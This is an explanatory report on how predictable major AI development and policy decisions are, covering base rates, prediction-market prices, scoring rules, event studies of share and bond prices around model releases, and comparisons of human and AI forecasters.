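# How Predictable Major AI Development Decisions Are, and What That Means for Influencing Them

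## What a major AI decision is and what predicting one means

A major AI decision is a choice by an identifiable company, agency, legislature or official that changes how people build, release or govern AI. Examples include OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and the United States government's October 7, 2022 ban on exporting advanced AI chips and the tools for making them to China. A legislature makes a major decision when it passes an AI bill, and arguably also when it lets the bill die.

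Predicting a decision means assigning probabilities to what the decision-maker will do, and when, before anyone announces it. Most AI forecasters have worked on a different problem, predicting how capable AI systems will become.

### Capability forecasts and decision forecasts

Predicting that a company will release a model in September is a forecast about a decision, while predicting that the model will reach a certain score by December is a forecast about capability. The two rely on different kinds of evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known success of capability forecasting. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They had thirty years of ratings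 to extend, but nobody has a series like that for a single decision, because a board votes on it once. A chief executive who favours a September release can also change course over a weekend.

Capability limits decisions, since a company can't release a model it doesn't have, but the decision to use a capability can come long after the capability exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, treats technical capability and deployment as separate targets. It cites a survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to work, only by 2116. Framing alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact size of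 the gap means little, but wording is unlikely to explain a difference of 69 years.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, criticises the questions in a tournament on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers. The tournament opened with questions about the number of language-processing papers, software's share of American GDP and the price-performance of graphics processors. Sempere suggested alternatives closer to impending decisions. One was whether funders would renew their grants to particular AI safety organisations, and an answer to that question would be a decision forecast in the sense used here.

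### One release, four questions

Suppose a company called Arden has finished training a model, and on June 1 a forecaster asks whether Arden will release it. That question includes at least four others: whether Arden will release the model this year, when it will do so, what the release will contain, and what restrictions will apply. Arden and the numbers below are invented.

| Question | Answer | Probability, given the answers above it | Probability of all answers so far |
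|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Arden releases the model this year | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| When | It does so by the end of September | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Content | It releases the full model, not a smaller version | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Restrictions | Any customer can use it from the first day | 0.20 | 0.054 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that a release is 90% likely, while the outcome that worries a security agency, the full model being open to everyone by September, has a chance of only about 5%. A forecaster who correctly predicts that there will be a release has shown very little ability to predict that more specific outcome. In other cases, the timing is easier to predict than the content. When a parliament votes on a fixed day, the date is certain, but the result may be equally likely to go either way.

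Each question also needs a rule for deciding the answer. For example, the rule might settle whether it counts as a release if Arden gives access to forty chosen customers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and checkable to be useful. This is harder than it sounds, and to ask about "leading labs", Sempere and colleagues had to define one as a lab that had, within the previous two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time.

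### Base rates and market prices

A forecaster can start estimating a probability like 0.90 from the base rate, which is how often past decisions of the same kind have gone a given way. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, a test set for automated policy analysis, counted 558 AI-related bills in six United States Congresses. Congress enacted 14 of them, or 2.5%. The last of the six sits until January 3, 2027, so the figure may still change slightly. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new AI bill in Congress could start from 2.5% and do fairly well, but one who always answers "no" will miss every bill that becomes law.

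Base rates alone can predict decisions surprisingly well. Le and colleagues tested predictions of whether a measure would pass, averaging the success rates on adopted and failed measures so that guessing scores 0.5. A rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. A language model given the bill scored 0.80, and it reached 0.89 only when it was also given the dated events leading up to the bill. For companies, the difficulty is finding the right class of past cases, since there are plenty of model releases to count but very few halted training runs.

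Another source of probabilities is prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 62 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 75% chance expects to gain 13 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50% sells, which pushes it down. If buying and selling balance at 62 cents, the group's rough probability is 62%. Two major exchanges are Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, which a United States federal agency regulates. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly and compete for scores instead of money.

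Reading a price as a probability is safe only if the market is calibrated, meaning that about 62% of the contracts trading at 62 cents end in "yes". Nam Anh Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this on 353 million trades by fitting

$$\text{logit}(P) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $p$ is the price and $P$ is how often contracts at that price come true. When $a$ is near zero, $b = 1$ means that readers can take prices at face value, and $b > 1$ means that prices sit too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi, $b$ was 1.83 between two days and a month before the close. On that slope alone, a political contract at 70 cents a week out corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Weather contracts in their last two days erred in the opposite direction. AI decisions had no category of their own, and technology launches on Polymarket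 fell into a leftover group outside the comparison. So the study gives no way to tell whether 70 cents on a model release means 70%, 83% or something lower.

Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, and comparing the prices shows both whether traders expect an event and when. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) call such a set a deadline ladder in *Whether Is Not When*. On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the contract for a strike by February 28 traded at 0.20, the one for March 31 at 0.63 and the one for December 31 at 0.75. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives about 0.27, the probability traders put on a strike within the week if one came at all that year. Traders therefore expected a strike that year, but probably not within the week, which the February price alone would not have shown.

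Fan and colleagues compared prices with simple reference forecasts across 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. They found that only about one eighth of the information the prices added concerned the date. The uncertainty interval for that part includes zero, so the prices may have added no information about timing. Almost all of the timing information they measured came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. Nobody has done the same analysis for AI releases, but if they behave similarly, outsiders should expect to learn that a release is coming well before they learn the day.

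### Scheduled, triggered and discretionary decisions

How predictable a decision is depends largely on what prompts it. Scheduled decisions must be made by a fixed date, such as the end of a legislative session. Triggered decisions follow an event, such as an accident or a court ruling. Discretionary decisions, which include most model releases, are made whenever the decision-maker chooses.

Political scientists have a similar scheme for how issues reach a government's agenda. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) describes four types of what John Kingdon called policy windows, short periods when an issue can get government attention. Routine windows open with elections, budgets and other fixed procedures, so they match scheduled decisions. Discretionary windows depend on individual politicians. Random windows open after crises, and spillover windows open when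 a related issue is already under discussion. Both resemble triggered decisions. Howlett counted mentions of six issues, including acid rain and capital punishment, in the Canadian parliament from 1977 to 1992. Mentions of all six moved with institutional events. Discretionary windows seemed infrequent, and he found no evidence of random ones.

That last result deserves some suspicion, because Howlett tested whether each whole series looked like noise. That test could easily miss a surge after a crisis if the series otherwise follows the parliamentary calendar. Many of the institutional correlations were also weak, and an issue can be mentioned in parliament without leading to a decision.

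The market data show more directly how much a schedule matters. Fan and colleagues compared 51 central-bank rate decisions, whose dates were public, with 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. One day ahead, the contract on what actually happened was priced at 0.5 or higher for all 51 rate decisions, but for only 56% of the unscheduled events that had a contract trading. Seven days ahead, the shares were 98% and 43%. Central banks also tend to signal their intentions, so the schedule doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the unscheduled events, the median price a day ahead was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls but 0.32 for military strikes, presumably because talks take visible preparation while attackers have strong reasons to hide their plans. AI decisions also include both kinds, since a bill goes through hearings and committee votes in public, while a board can remove a chief executive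 without telling anyone first.

Some decisions fit more than one category. Sarma and colleagues point out that four laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic released new ones within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026. Each company was free to choose its release date, but some may have chosen it because of what a competitor was about to do, which would make the release partly triggered. We can't tell from the dates alone.

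A schedule mainly provides lead time, the time between when outsiders can start to expect a decision and when the decision-maker takes it. Lead time matters to outside actors, meaning anyone who wants to affect a decision but lacks the authority to make it, such as a campaign group, a researcher, an investor, a rival firm or another public body. Howlett observes that interest groups have to plan around the issues they expect to come up, and that these expectations determine whether they spend on lawsuits or on public campaigns. Outsiders may know the date of a scheduled decision years ahead but have almost no advance notice of its content. Lead time for a triggered decision starts when the trigger occurs.

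### Predictable to whom

An employee who can see a launch date on an internal calendar can be nearly certain of it when the public is still unsure. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by December 13. It did so on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The bets are consistent with leaked information but don't prove it, because lucky or attentive outsiders could have made them too. Insider trading is still a reasonable concern, since Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee for allegedly using confidential information on prediction markets.

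Insiders' bets don't necessarily help other people predict events. In the geopolitical markets, Fan and colleagues found a small group of large accounts that seemed to have real skill at betting on dates. But adding any group's recent trades to the current price did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within days.

Decision-makers know their own intentions best, but they may not have formed any yet. If Arden's chief executive plans to choose a release date in August, after the safety tests, an employee has no date to leak in June. Even an insider who knows the test schedule and what the chief executive is leaning towards might only be able to say "probably September". The chief executive can't be certain either, since the tests might go badly. So part of the uncertainty comes from secrecy, which a leak can remove, and part exists because nobody has made the choice yet.

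### Hindsight and the missing dataset

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Their explanations focus on the signs that pointed to the actual outcome and omit equally strong signs that pointed elsewhere. After the strike on Iran, a writer could have convincingly explained its timing, but the prices that Fan and colleagues collected show that traders considered it unlikely the day before. On January 14, traders put the probability of a strike by January 31 at 0.78, and none came. The contract for February 28 stood near 0.6 on January 30 and had fallen to 0.07 one day before the strike.

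People also remember correct predictions more readily than wrong ones, and a vague prediction ("something big is coming from them this autumn") can be read to fit almost any outcome. For these reasons, evidence that a decision was predictable has to be a dated forecast, recorded before the outcome and specific enough that it could have turned out wrong, rather than a recollection that everyone knew.

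Language models have the same problem, since the training data of a model trained on text from after the event may include the outcome. Le and colleagues' main predictor for measures from 2024 onward was therefore a model whose training data ended in September 2021. They label their best score for predicting passage, 0.96, as contaminated and keep it only as an upper bound.

A proper test of how predictable AI decisions are would need a dataset that pairs each decision with forecasts recorded in advance. Two searches of the preprint repository arXiv, covering papers since June 2025, found none, though one may well exist elsewhere. The closest match was the collection behind *GPS-Bench*, which covers 1,233 AI policy instruments. It records how companies responded to policies, such as Nvidia's commitment of $30 million to a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, but it is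 organised around public policies rather than companies' own choices about releasing or pausing models. Models also made most of its predictions after the fact. *GPS-Bench* does set aside 68 dated predictions on pending measures, with scoring planned for after the current Congress ends. *LEAF* (2026), a general forecasting benchmark, takes outcomes from the prediction market Polymarket but groups AI with the rest of technology.

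Someone could build the missing dataset from prediction market records, since Polymarket's trades are public and timestamped. But a dataset drawn only from markets would tend to omit the decisions that surprised people most, and so would overstate how predictable AI decisions are. Markets have no price for an event if nobody thought to create a contract for it, and contracts often open late. For 76 of the 208 geopolitical events that Fan and colleagues studied, the most heavily traded contract opened less than a week before the event.

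## How to measure whether a decision was predictable

Anyone with a dated forecast and a known outcome can score one against the other. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives Arden, the invented company from the previous section, a 90% chance of releasing its model this year scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time.

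Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome rewards honesty. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%, where lower is better. If the difference were not squared, the same person would get the best expected score by claiming to be certain.

A second measure is surprise, in bits:

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An outcome given 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An outcome given 5% carries about 4.3 bits, slightly more than a coin landing heads four times in a row. Surprise distinguishes between very confident mistakes better than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their surprises are about 6.6 and 10 bits. If a forecaster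 gave 0% to an event that happened, the surprise is infinite.

Surprises measured in bits also add up across the parts of a decision, so they can show which part outsiders failed to foresee. Suppose Arden releases its full model to every customer in August. The forecaster in the earlier example gave the four parts of that outcome probabilities of 0.90, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.20, so their surprises are 0.15, 1.32, 0.42 and 2.32 bits. These sum to 4.2 bits, the same as the surprise of the whole outcome, which the forecaster gave a probability of 5.4%. More than half of the total comes from the lack of restrictions, and very little from Arden releasing something at all.

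### Skill over the base rate

A low score can come from an easy question. Congress passed 2.5% of the AI bills that Le and colleagues counted, so a forecaster who says 2.5% every time averages about 0.024 on the Brier score without reading any of them. Skill compares a forecaster with that kind of reference:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{base rate}}}$$

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the base rate, and 1 means they were perfect. An analyst who studies every bill and averages a Brier score of 0.020 has a skill score of only about 0.18, even though 0.020 is far better than the 0.25 from giving every bill a 50% chance.

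The same comparison can be made for a single decision by measuring surprise in bits. A bill that passes carries 5.3 bits of surprise at the base rate. If forecasters had raised their estimate of its chances to 40% the week before, 1.3 bits of surprise remained, so the evidence available by then had removed 4 bits. The result depends on the base rate, and sensible people may choose very different base rates for a decision with few precedents.

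### Scoring a forecast of a date

Forecasts of timing usually spread probability over many possible dates. The simplest way to score one is to calculate the surprise of the month in which the event happened, but this ignores near misses. Suppose Arden releases in September. Forecaster A gave 30% to August, 40% to September and 30% to October. Forecaster B gave 30% to July, 40% to September and 30% to December. Both forecasts get a surprise of 1.3 bits, even though A put the remaining 60% on months closer to September.

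The ranked probability score fixes this by turning the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each deadline:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_k (F_k - O_k)^2$$

$F_k$ is the forecast probability that the decision comes by deadline $k$, and $O_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. With deadlines at the end of each month from July to November, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.45. A deadline ladder on Polymarket gives the values of $F_k$ directly, so anyone can score the traders this way.

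Many forecasters state an interval instead, such as "80% likely between August 10 and October 20". If they are calibrated, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside their 80% intervals. Checking this takes a fair number of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 such intervals should expect 16 to contain the outcome, but the count will be anywhere from 13 to 19 about 96% of the time. The width of the intervals also matters, because an interval from tomorrow to 2040 will nearly always contain the outcome but is too wide to be useful.

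Checking only the decisions that have already happened also makes overly early forecasts look more accurate than they were. If a forecaster said in June that a release would come by August, and it still hasn't happened by December, the forecast was wrong, but a count of completed releases leaves it out.

### Reading a price path

Traders revise a market's forecast all day, so a plot of the price shows roughly when outsiders learned of a decision. The public lead time is the time between the probability's decisive move and the decision. Suppose the contract on an Arden release by the end of September sits near 0.40 all summer, then jumps to 0.85 on September 9, when someone finds the model's name in a public software library. Arden releases the model on September 16. The public lead time was seven days, and the jump removed 1.1 of the 1.3 bits of surprise.

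Real price paths can reverse sharply. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) tracks the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election through election night in 2004. The price fell by about 30 points between 3 and 5 p.m. because of leaked exit polls, then rose by 65 points between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. as the votes came in. Dating the public's knowledge from the first big move would get both the hour and the winner wrong. Even after the television networks called Ohio for Bush, the price stayed between 90% and 95%.

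One sensible rule is to measure lead time from the last time the price crossed 80% and stayed there until the decision. But nobody watching live can tell whether the price will stay there. The January contract on a strike against Iran, described in the previous section, reached 0.78, and no strike came that month. An analysis of lead times therefore also has to count how often the price crossed 80% and no decision followed. Contracts with a deadline also lose value as days pass without news, so a slow decline doesn't necessarily mean that traders have learned anything.

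OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) notes that an active Polymarket contract on the week of release began to rise on August 3. That gives a lead time of four days at most, since the start of a rise isn't yet a decisive move. He adds that information about how much better the model would be had been trickling out for months, so the public knew something about the model well before prices in this market reflected the release timing.

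### Event studies

Many decisions never get a prediction-market contract, but shares and bonds trade every business day. An event study measures how far asset prices moved around an announcement beyond what the general market explains. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the method as assuming that investors act on new information at once. If they do, an unusual move suggests that at least part of the announcement was news to them.

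1. Fix the event date. This is the day on which the market first learns of the event, as Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, put it.
2. Choose an event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. Leaks favour a long window and unrelated news favours a short one.
3. Choose an earlier estimation window that doesn't overlap with it, to learn how the share normally behaves. According to EventStudyTools' *event study application blueprint*, MacKinlay's own example uses 250 days for this and 41 days for the event, and results change little once the estimation window exceeds about 100 days.
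4. Over the estimation window, fit a line that predicts the share's return $R_{i,t}$ from the market's return $R_{m,t}$. The line has an intercept $\hat\alpha_i$ and a slope $\hat\beta_i$.
5. For each day in the event window, subtract the predicted return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return:

$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{m,t})$$

6. Add up the abnormal returns over the window and compare the total with the share's ordinary ups and downs.

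If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, with an intercept of zero, and it falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −4.5%.

### When investors half expect the decision

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would cut the value of a chipmaker's shares by 10%, from 100 to 90. If investors think the rule is 60% likely, they will pay $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 100 = 94$ per share. When the government announces the rule, the price falls by only 4, from 94 to 90. It had already fallen by 6 as investors came to expect the rule. If the government drops the plan instead, the price rises by 6, back to 100, even though no policy has changed.

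To recover the full effect $E$, Snowberg and colleagues divide the price change by the part of the probability that was still open:

$$E = \frac{s_{t'} - s_t}{1 - \pi}$$

Here $s_t$ and $s_{t'}$ are the prices at the start and end of the window, and $\pi$ is the probability at the start. In the example, −4 divided by 0.4 gives −10. An analyst who wrongly guessed that $\pi$ was 30% would get −5.7, and one who guessed 90% would get −40.

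Guessing the event window and the prior probability can cause large errors, as the 2004 US election shows. Combining nine plausible windows with prior probabilities of 30%, 50% and 90% gave 27 estimates of how a Bush victory affected the S&P 500 share index, ranging from −7.5% to +12.8%. Only one of them matched the estimate from comparing share prices with the price of a contract on the election's outcome every half hour, which was a rise of 2.1% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

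A 4% fall in a share price could reflect a decision with a 10% effect that investors had thought 60% likely, or a decision with a 4% effect that they hadn't expected at all. So the size of a price reaction can't show how predictable a decision was without separate evidence of either its full effect or the probability investors had given it.

### Stock and bond prices around AI releases

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied share prices around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. They measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. For each release, they ranked American firms by how closely their shares had followed that growth over the preceding 13 weeks, then compared the top fifth with the bottom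 fifth. The table gives the gap between the two groups' returns, in percent. The adjusted columns remove the part of the gap predicted by five standard stock-market factors and recent momentum, estimated using data from 250 to 30 trading days before the release.

| Trading days around release | 29 frontier releases, raw | Adjusted | 36 other releases, raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
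| 0 to +1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 0 to +5 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Only one of the adjusted figures, the 0.93, is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The raw results for frontier releases are firmer. Measured from five days before release, the gap grew to about 3.5% and levelled off about five days after. Roughly half of it seems to have opened before the release, since 1.73 points came from release day onwards. The normal gap in weeks without a frontier release was about 0.34%, too small to account for the part that opened earlier.

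That looks like anticipation, but releases close together could produce the same pattern. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, so the days before Google's release include the reaction to OpenAI's.

Two other studies used United States government bonds. These pay fixed sums that don't depend on any AI company's profits, so changes in their yields (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) are better evidence about the outlook for the whole economy. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first covered releases from 2023 and 2024. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI made releases. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

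To check for luck, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After a correction for the many bonds tested, the chance of random dates producing a result this extreme was 3.9% when the window was 15 trading days either side of each date, and 13% when it was 30. A different test, which doesn't assume that release dates are random, gave 8% and 15%. This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive.

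Björkegren repeated the exercise with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points 15 trading days after a closed release and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 after an open one, although in some of his checks the rise was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend. When he pooled all the releases, the effect was near zero. He also points out that the first Andrews and Farboodi estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields, which averaged about 4.25%, by 1.5 percentage points, a large effect for a handful of product launches.

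The bond studies differ on what makes a release matter. Andrews and Farboodi found significant falls around the 17 releases where the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier, but not around the 13 where it moved later. Björkegren made the same split in his wider sample and found no meaningful difference. With so few events, adding or removing one type of model can change the conclusion.

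Both bond studies account for anticipation by starting to measure before the release. Andrews and Farboodi note that some outsiders had early access to models. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before release, and Björkegren finds some movement over the last seven. Starting early captures the effect of leaks during the measurement window but not what investors already expected when it began, and none of the three studies corrects for those expectations by dividing by $1 - \pi$. A price reaction also isn't evidence that the release decision was hard to forecast, because investors who were certain a model was coming may still have been surprised by what it could do.

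### Where the measures go wrong

Forecasting scores cover only the questions somebody asked. A former technology chief of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company argues in Asterisk (2026) that a story must already be quite large before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. The article reports that prediction markets are good for monitoring known risks, but it reports no evidence that they detect new ones. One remedy is to ask the same list of questions every quarter, whether or not they are in the news.

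Even when a market exists for a question, few people may trade on it. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 each, according to Asterisk. One of them priced a surge in German cases at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, so the surge that followed was a surprise of 5.1 bits. When the best offer to buy a contract is 30 cents and the best offer to sell is 50, an analyst can justify reporting a surprise of anything from 1 to 1.7 bits if the event happens. The article examined 5,703 settled markets on useful topics and found that higher volume went with better accuracy in those lasting 90 days or more, but found no significant link in shorter ones. It also judged the existing AI markets too poor to guide decisions, partly because some are bets on which model is best that week, settled by a public vote. The author's company sells a rival product.

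If a prediction market's rules are unclear, its price can reflect uncertainty about the rules rather than about the decision. Suppose traders see a 90% chance that Arden will give its model to forty chosen customers, a 5% chance of a full release and a 5% chance of no release. If they think there's a 50% chance that giving it to forty customers counts as a release, a contract on whether Arden will release the model should trade at 0.50, even though traders have little doubt about what Arden will do. Researchers face the same problem when they date past releases. For Gemini 2.0, Borri and colleagues use December 11, 2024, while Andrews and Farboodi use January 30, 2025, when Google released the Flash version. A forecast that Gemini 2.0 would be released by the end of 2024 would be right under the first date and wrong under the second.

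The date when investors react can differ from both. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but Nvidia's shares fell sharply on January 27, so a two-day window starting at the release would miss the fall.

Unrelated news can reverse a result. A standard event study of the night of the 2006 congressional elections could have found that the Democrats' capture of the House lowered share prices by over 2%. A window long enough to include Donald Rumsfeld's resignation as defence secretary would have shown a rise of over 2%. Snowberg and colleagues used the election contracts to isolate the effect and found that shares did not respond to the House result. The AI studies have the same problem. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after dropping any single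 date, but dropping some combinations of two or three dates removed the statistical significance.

A single decision can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If someone gave an event a 5% chance and it happened, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one time in twenty. If one forecaster said 30%, another said 60% and the event occurred, the outcome favours the second by only two to one. It takes about 50 independent contracts priced at 70 cents to tell whether a market's contracts at that price come true 70% of the time or 83%. Analysts can reach that many by pooling releases, bills and export rules, but the pooled figure is an average, so a good record on releases could hide a poor one on boardroom decisions.

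## Methods for forecasting what companies and governments will decide

### Base rates and intervals

A base rate is a reasonable starting forecast when there are plenty of past cases. With few cases it can mislead, since a company that has never paused training would get a 0% chance of ever doing so. A common fix is Laplace's rule of succession,

$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

where $n$ is the number of past opportunities and $s$ is how often the event happened. If Arden, the invented company, has trained ten models without a pause, the rule gives a chance of 1/12, or about 8%, for the eleventh. The rule assumes that the underlying chance stays constant, which is a poor assumption just after an accident.

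To estimate when a decision will come, the forecaster looks at the gaps between past decisions. Suppose Arden's last eight gaps between releases were 60, 75, 90, 95, 110, 120, 150 and 200 days, and its latest release was 100 days ago. Four of the gaps lasted longer than 100 days, and two of those four ended by day 130, so the chance of a release in the next 30 days is about 50%. Dividing by all eight gaps would wrongly give 25%, because it ignores the 100 days that have already passed. Four cases are too few for much confidence, and a company's pace can change. Forecasters can use the same method for OpenAI's releases. To forecast whether a governor will veto a bill, they can start from the governor's past veto rate.

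Much of the success of the jurisdiction-only rule in GPS-Bench seems to come from knowing whether a measure was a United States federal bill. Le and colleagues note that this fact alone gave better forecasts than their language-model forecaster on the full list. Telling bills apart within the United States was much harder. Three language models given little more than the titles of 329 American bills scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

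### Procedural signals

A bill has to clear a known series of steps, so a forecaster can list the ones that remain and estimate the chance of clearing each. Suppose a bill has passed one chamber of a state legislature. The other chamber has a 60% chance of voting before the session ends and an 80% chance of passing the bill if it votes. If the bill passes, the governor has an 85% chance of signing it. The chance that the bill becomes law is $0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.85$, or about 41%. When the legislative calendar changes, the forecaster can update the affected estimate and keep the others. For example, a scheduled floor vote moves the first probability towards 1, while a missed committee deadline can move it close to 0.

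Companies and agencies also leave records, such as lobbying disclosures, reports to securities regulators and past enforcement actions. Le and colleagues gave language models an actor's public record and tested whether they could reproduce behaviour held back from it. The models scored 0.94 on how legislators voted, 0.69 on whether companies supported, opposed or complied with a measure, and 0.57 on whether agencies made a rule, enforced one or waited. The three scores use different measures, so only their rough order is informative. That order is consistent with discretionary decisions being harder to predict than scheduled ones. Le and colleagues also caution that public records capture visible behaviour better than private negotiation, which is a serious gap for decisions made in boardrooms.

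### Crowds, professionals and published predictions

A forecasting platform can combine many people's forecasts. If one forecaster says 40%, another says 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.20, but the average forecast of 60% scores 0.16 (lower is better). The average forecast's score is never worse than the forecasters' average score. But averaging can't add information that none of the forecasters have, so a thousand outsiders may still miss a secret board vote.

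Professional forecasters are chosen for their record on earlier questions, and the best are often called superforecasters. On Metaculus, professionals score higher than the combined forecast of all users. They are best suited to precise questions that are worth some expense. Hiring a team can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

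Industry experts also publish predictions outside forecasting platforms. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions that this annual industry review has made since 2018 and graded itself. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits earn half credit. The 14 predictions labelled policy or geopolitics did slightly worse, with 5 hits, 5 partial hits and 4 misses, or 36% and 54% on the same two measures.

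Some of the grading is lenient. In 2023 the review predicted that a regulator would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 American election. It graded this a partial hit, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." In 2025 it predicted that a major laboratory would go back to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the United States administration. It recorded a hit because several companies had released or promised open models, but gave no evidence about their motive. Downgrading the first to a miss and the second to a partial would cut the policy and geopolitics figures to 29% and 46%. The review also predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models, but later broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and counted a hit.

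A forecast can also get one part of a decision right and another wrong. The review predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Trump issued an order against state laws in December 2025, though it relied on lawsuits and funding pressure, and the Court had not struck it down when the review graded the prediction a partial hit.

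None of these predictions came with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predicted events were unlikely and poor if they were nearly certain. The list contains both kinds. One of the safer predictions, that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, was correct but mostly required governments not to act.

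### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program, called a scaffold, that has it search, estimate and check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one built by the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters who rely on similar evidence can all make the same mistake.

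Metaculus has run live comparisons on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. In four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of its professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots every time, although in one quarter the lead was small enough to be luck. The gap has since narrowed. By May 2026, models without special scaffolding were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast. The essay puts the best scaffolded systems in July 2026 at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals, and predicts that they will draw level in about six months. The 31 is an estimate, made by extending the trend for plain models to July and adding nine months of progress to account for scaffolding.

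Individual contests are noisier, and the best bots and the best humans are now too close for one contest to separate them. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. In July, the same bot was 40th in the summer Cup, which was still under way.

These results show little about how well bots would predict company decisions, such as a model release or the removal of a chief executive, because none of the comparisons scores company decisions separately. Example questions from the Cup include who would win Nepal's elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. Preseen's bot also won a separate Metaculus contest, but that contest's questions were about finance.

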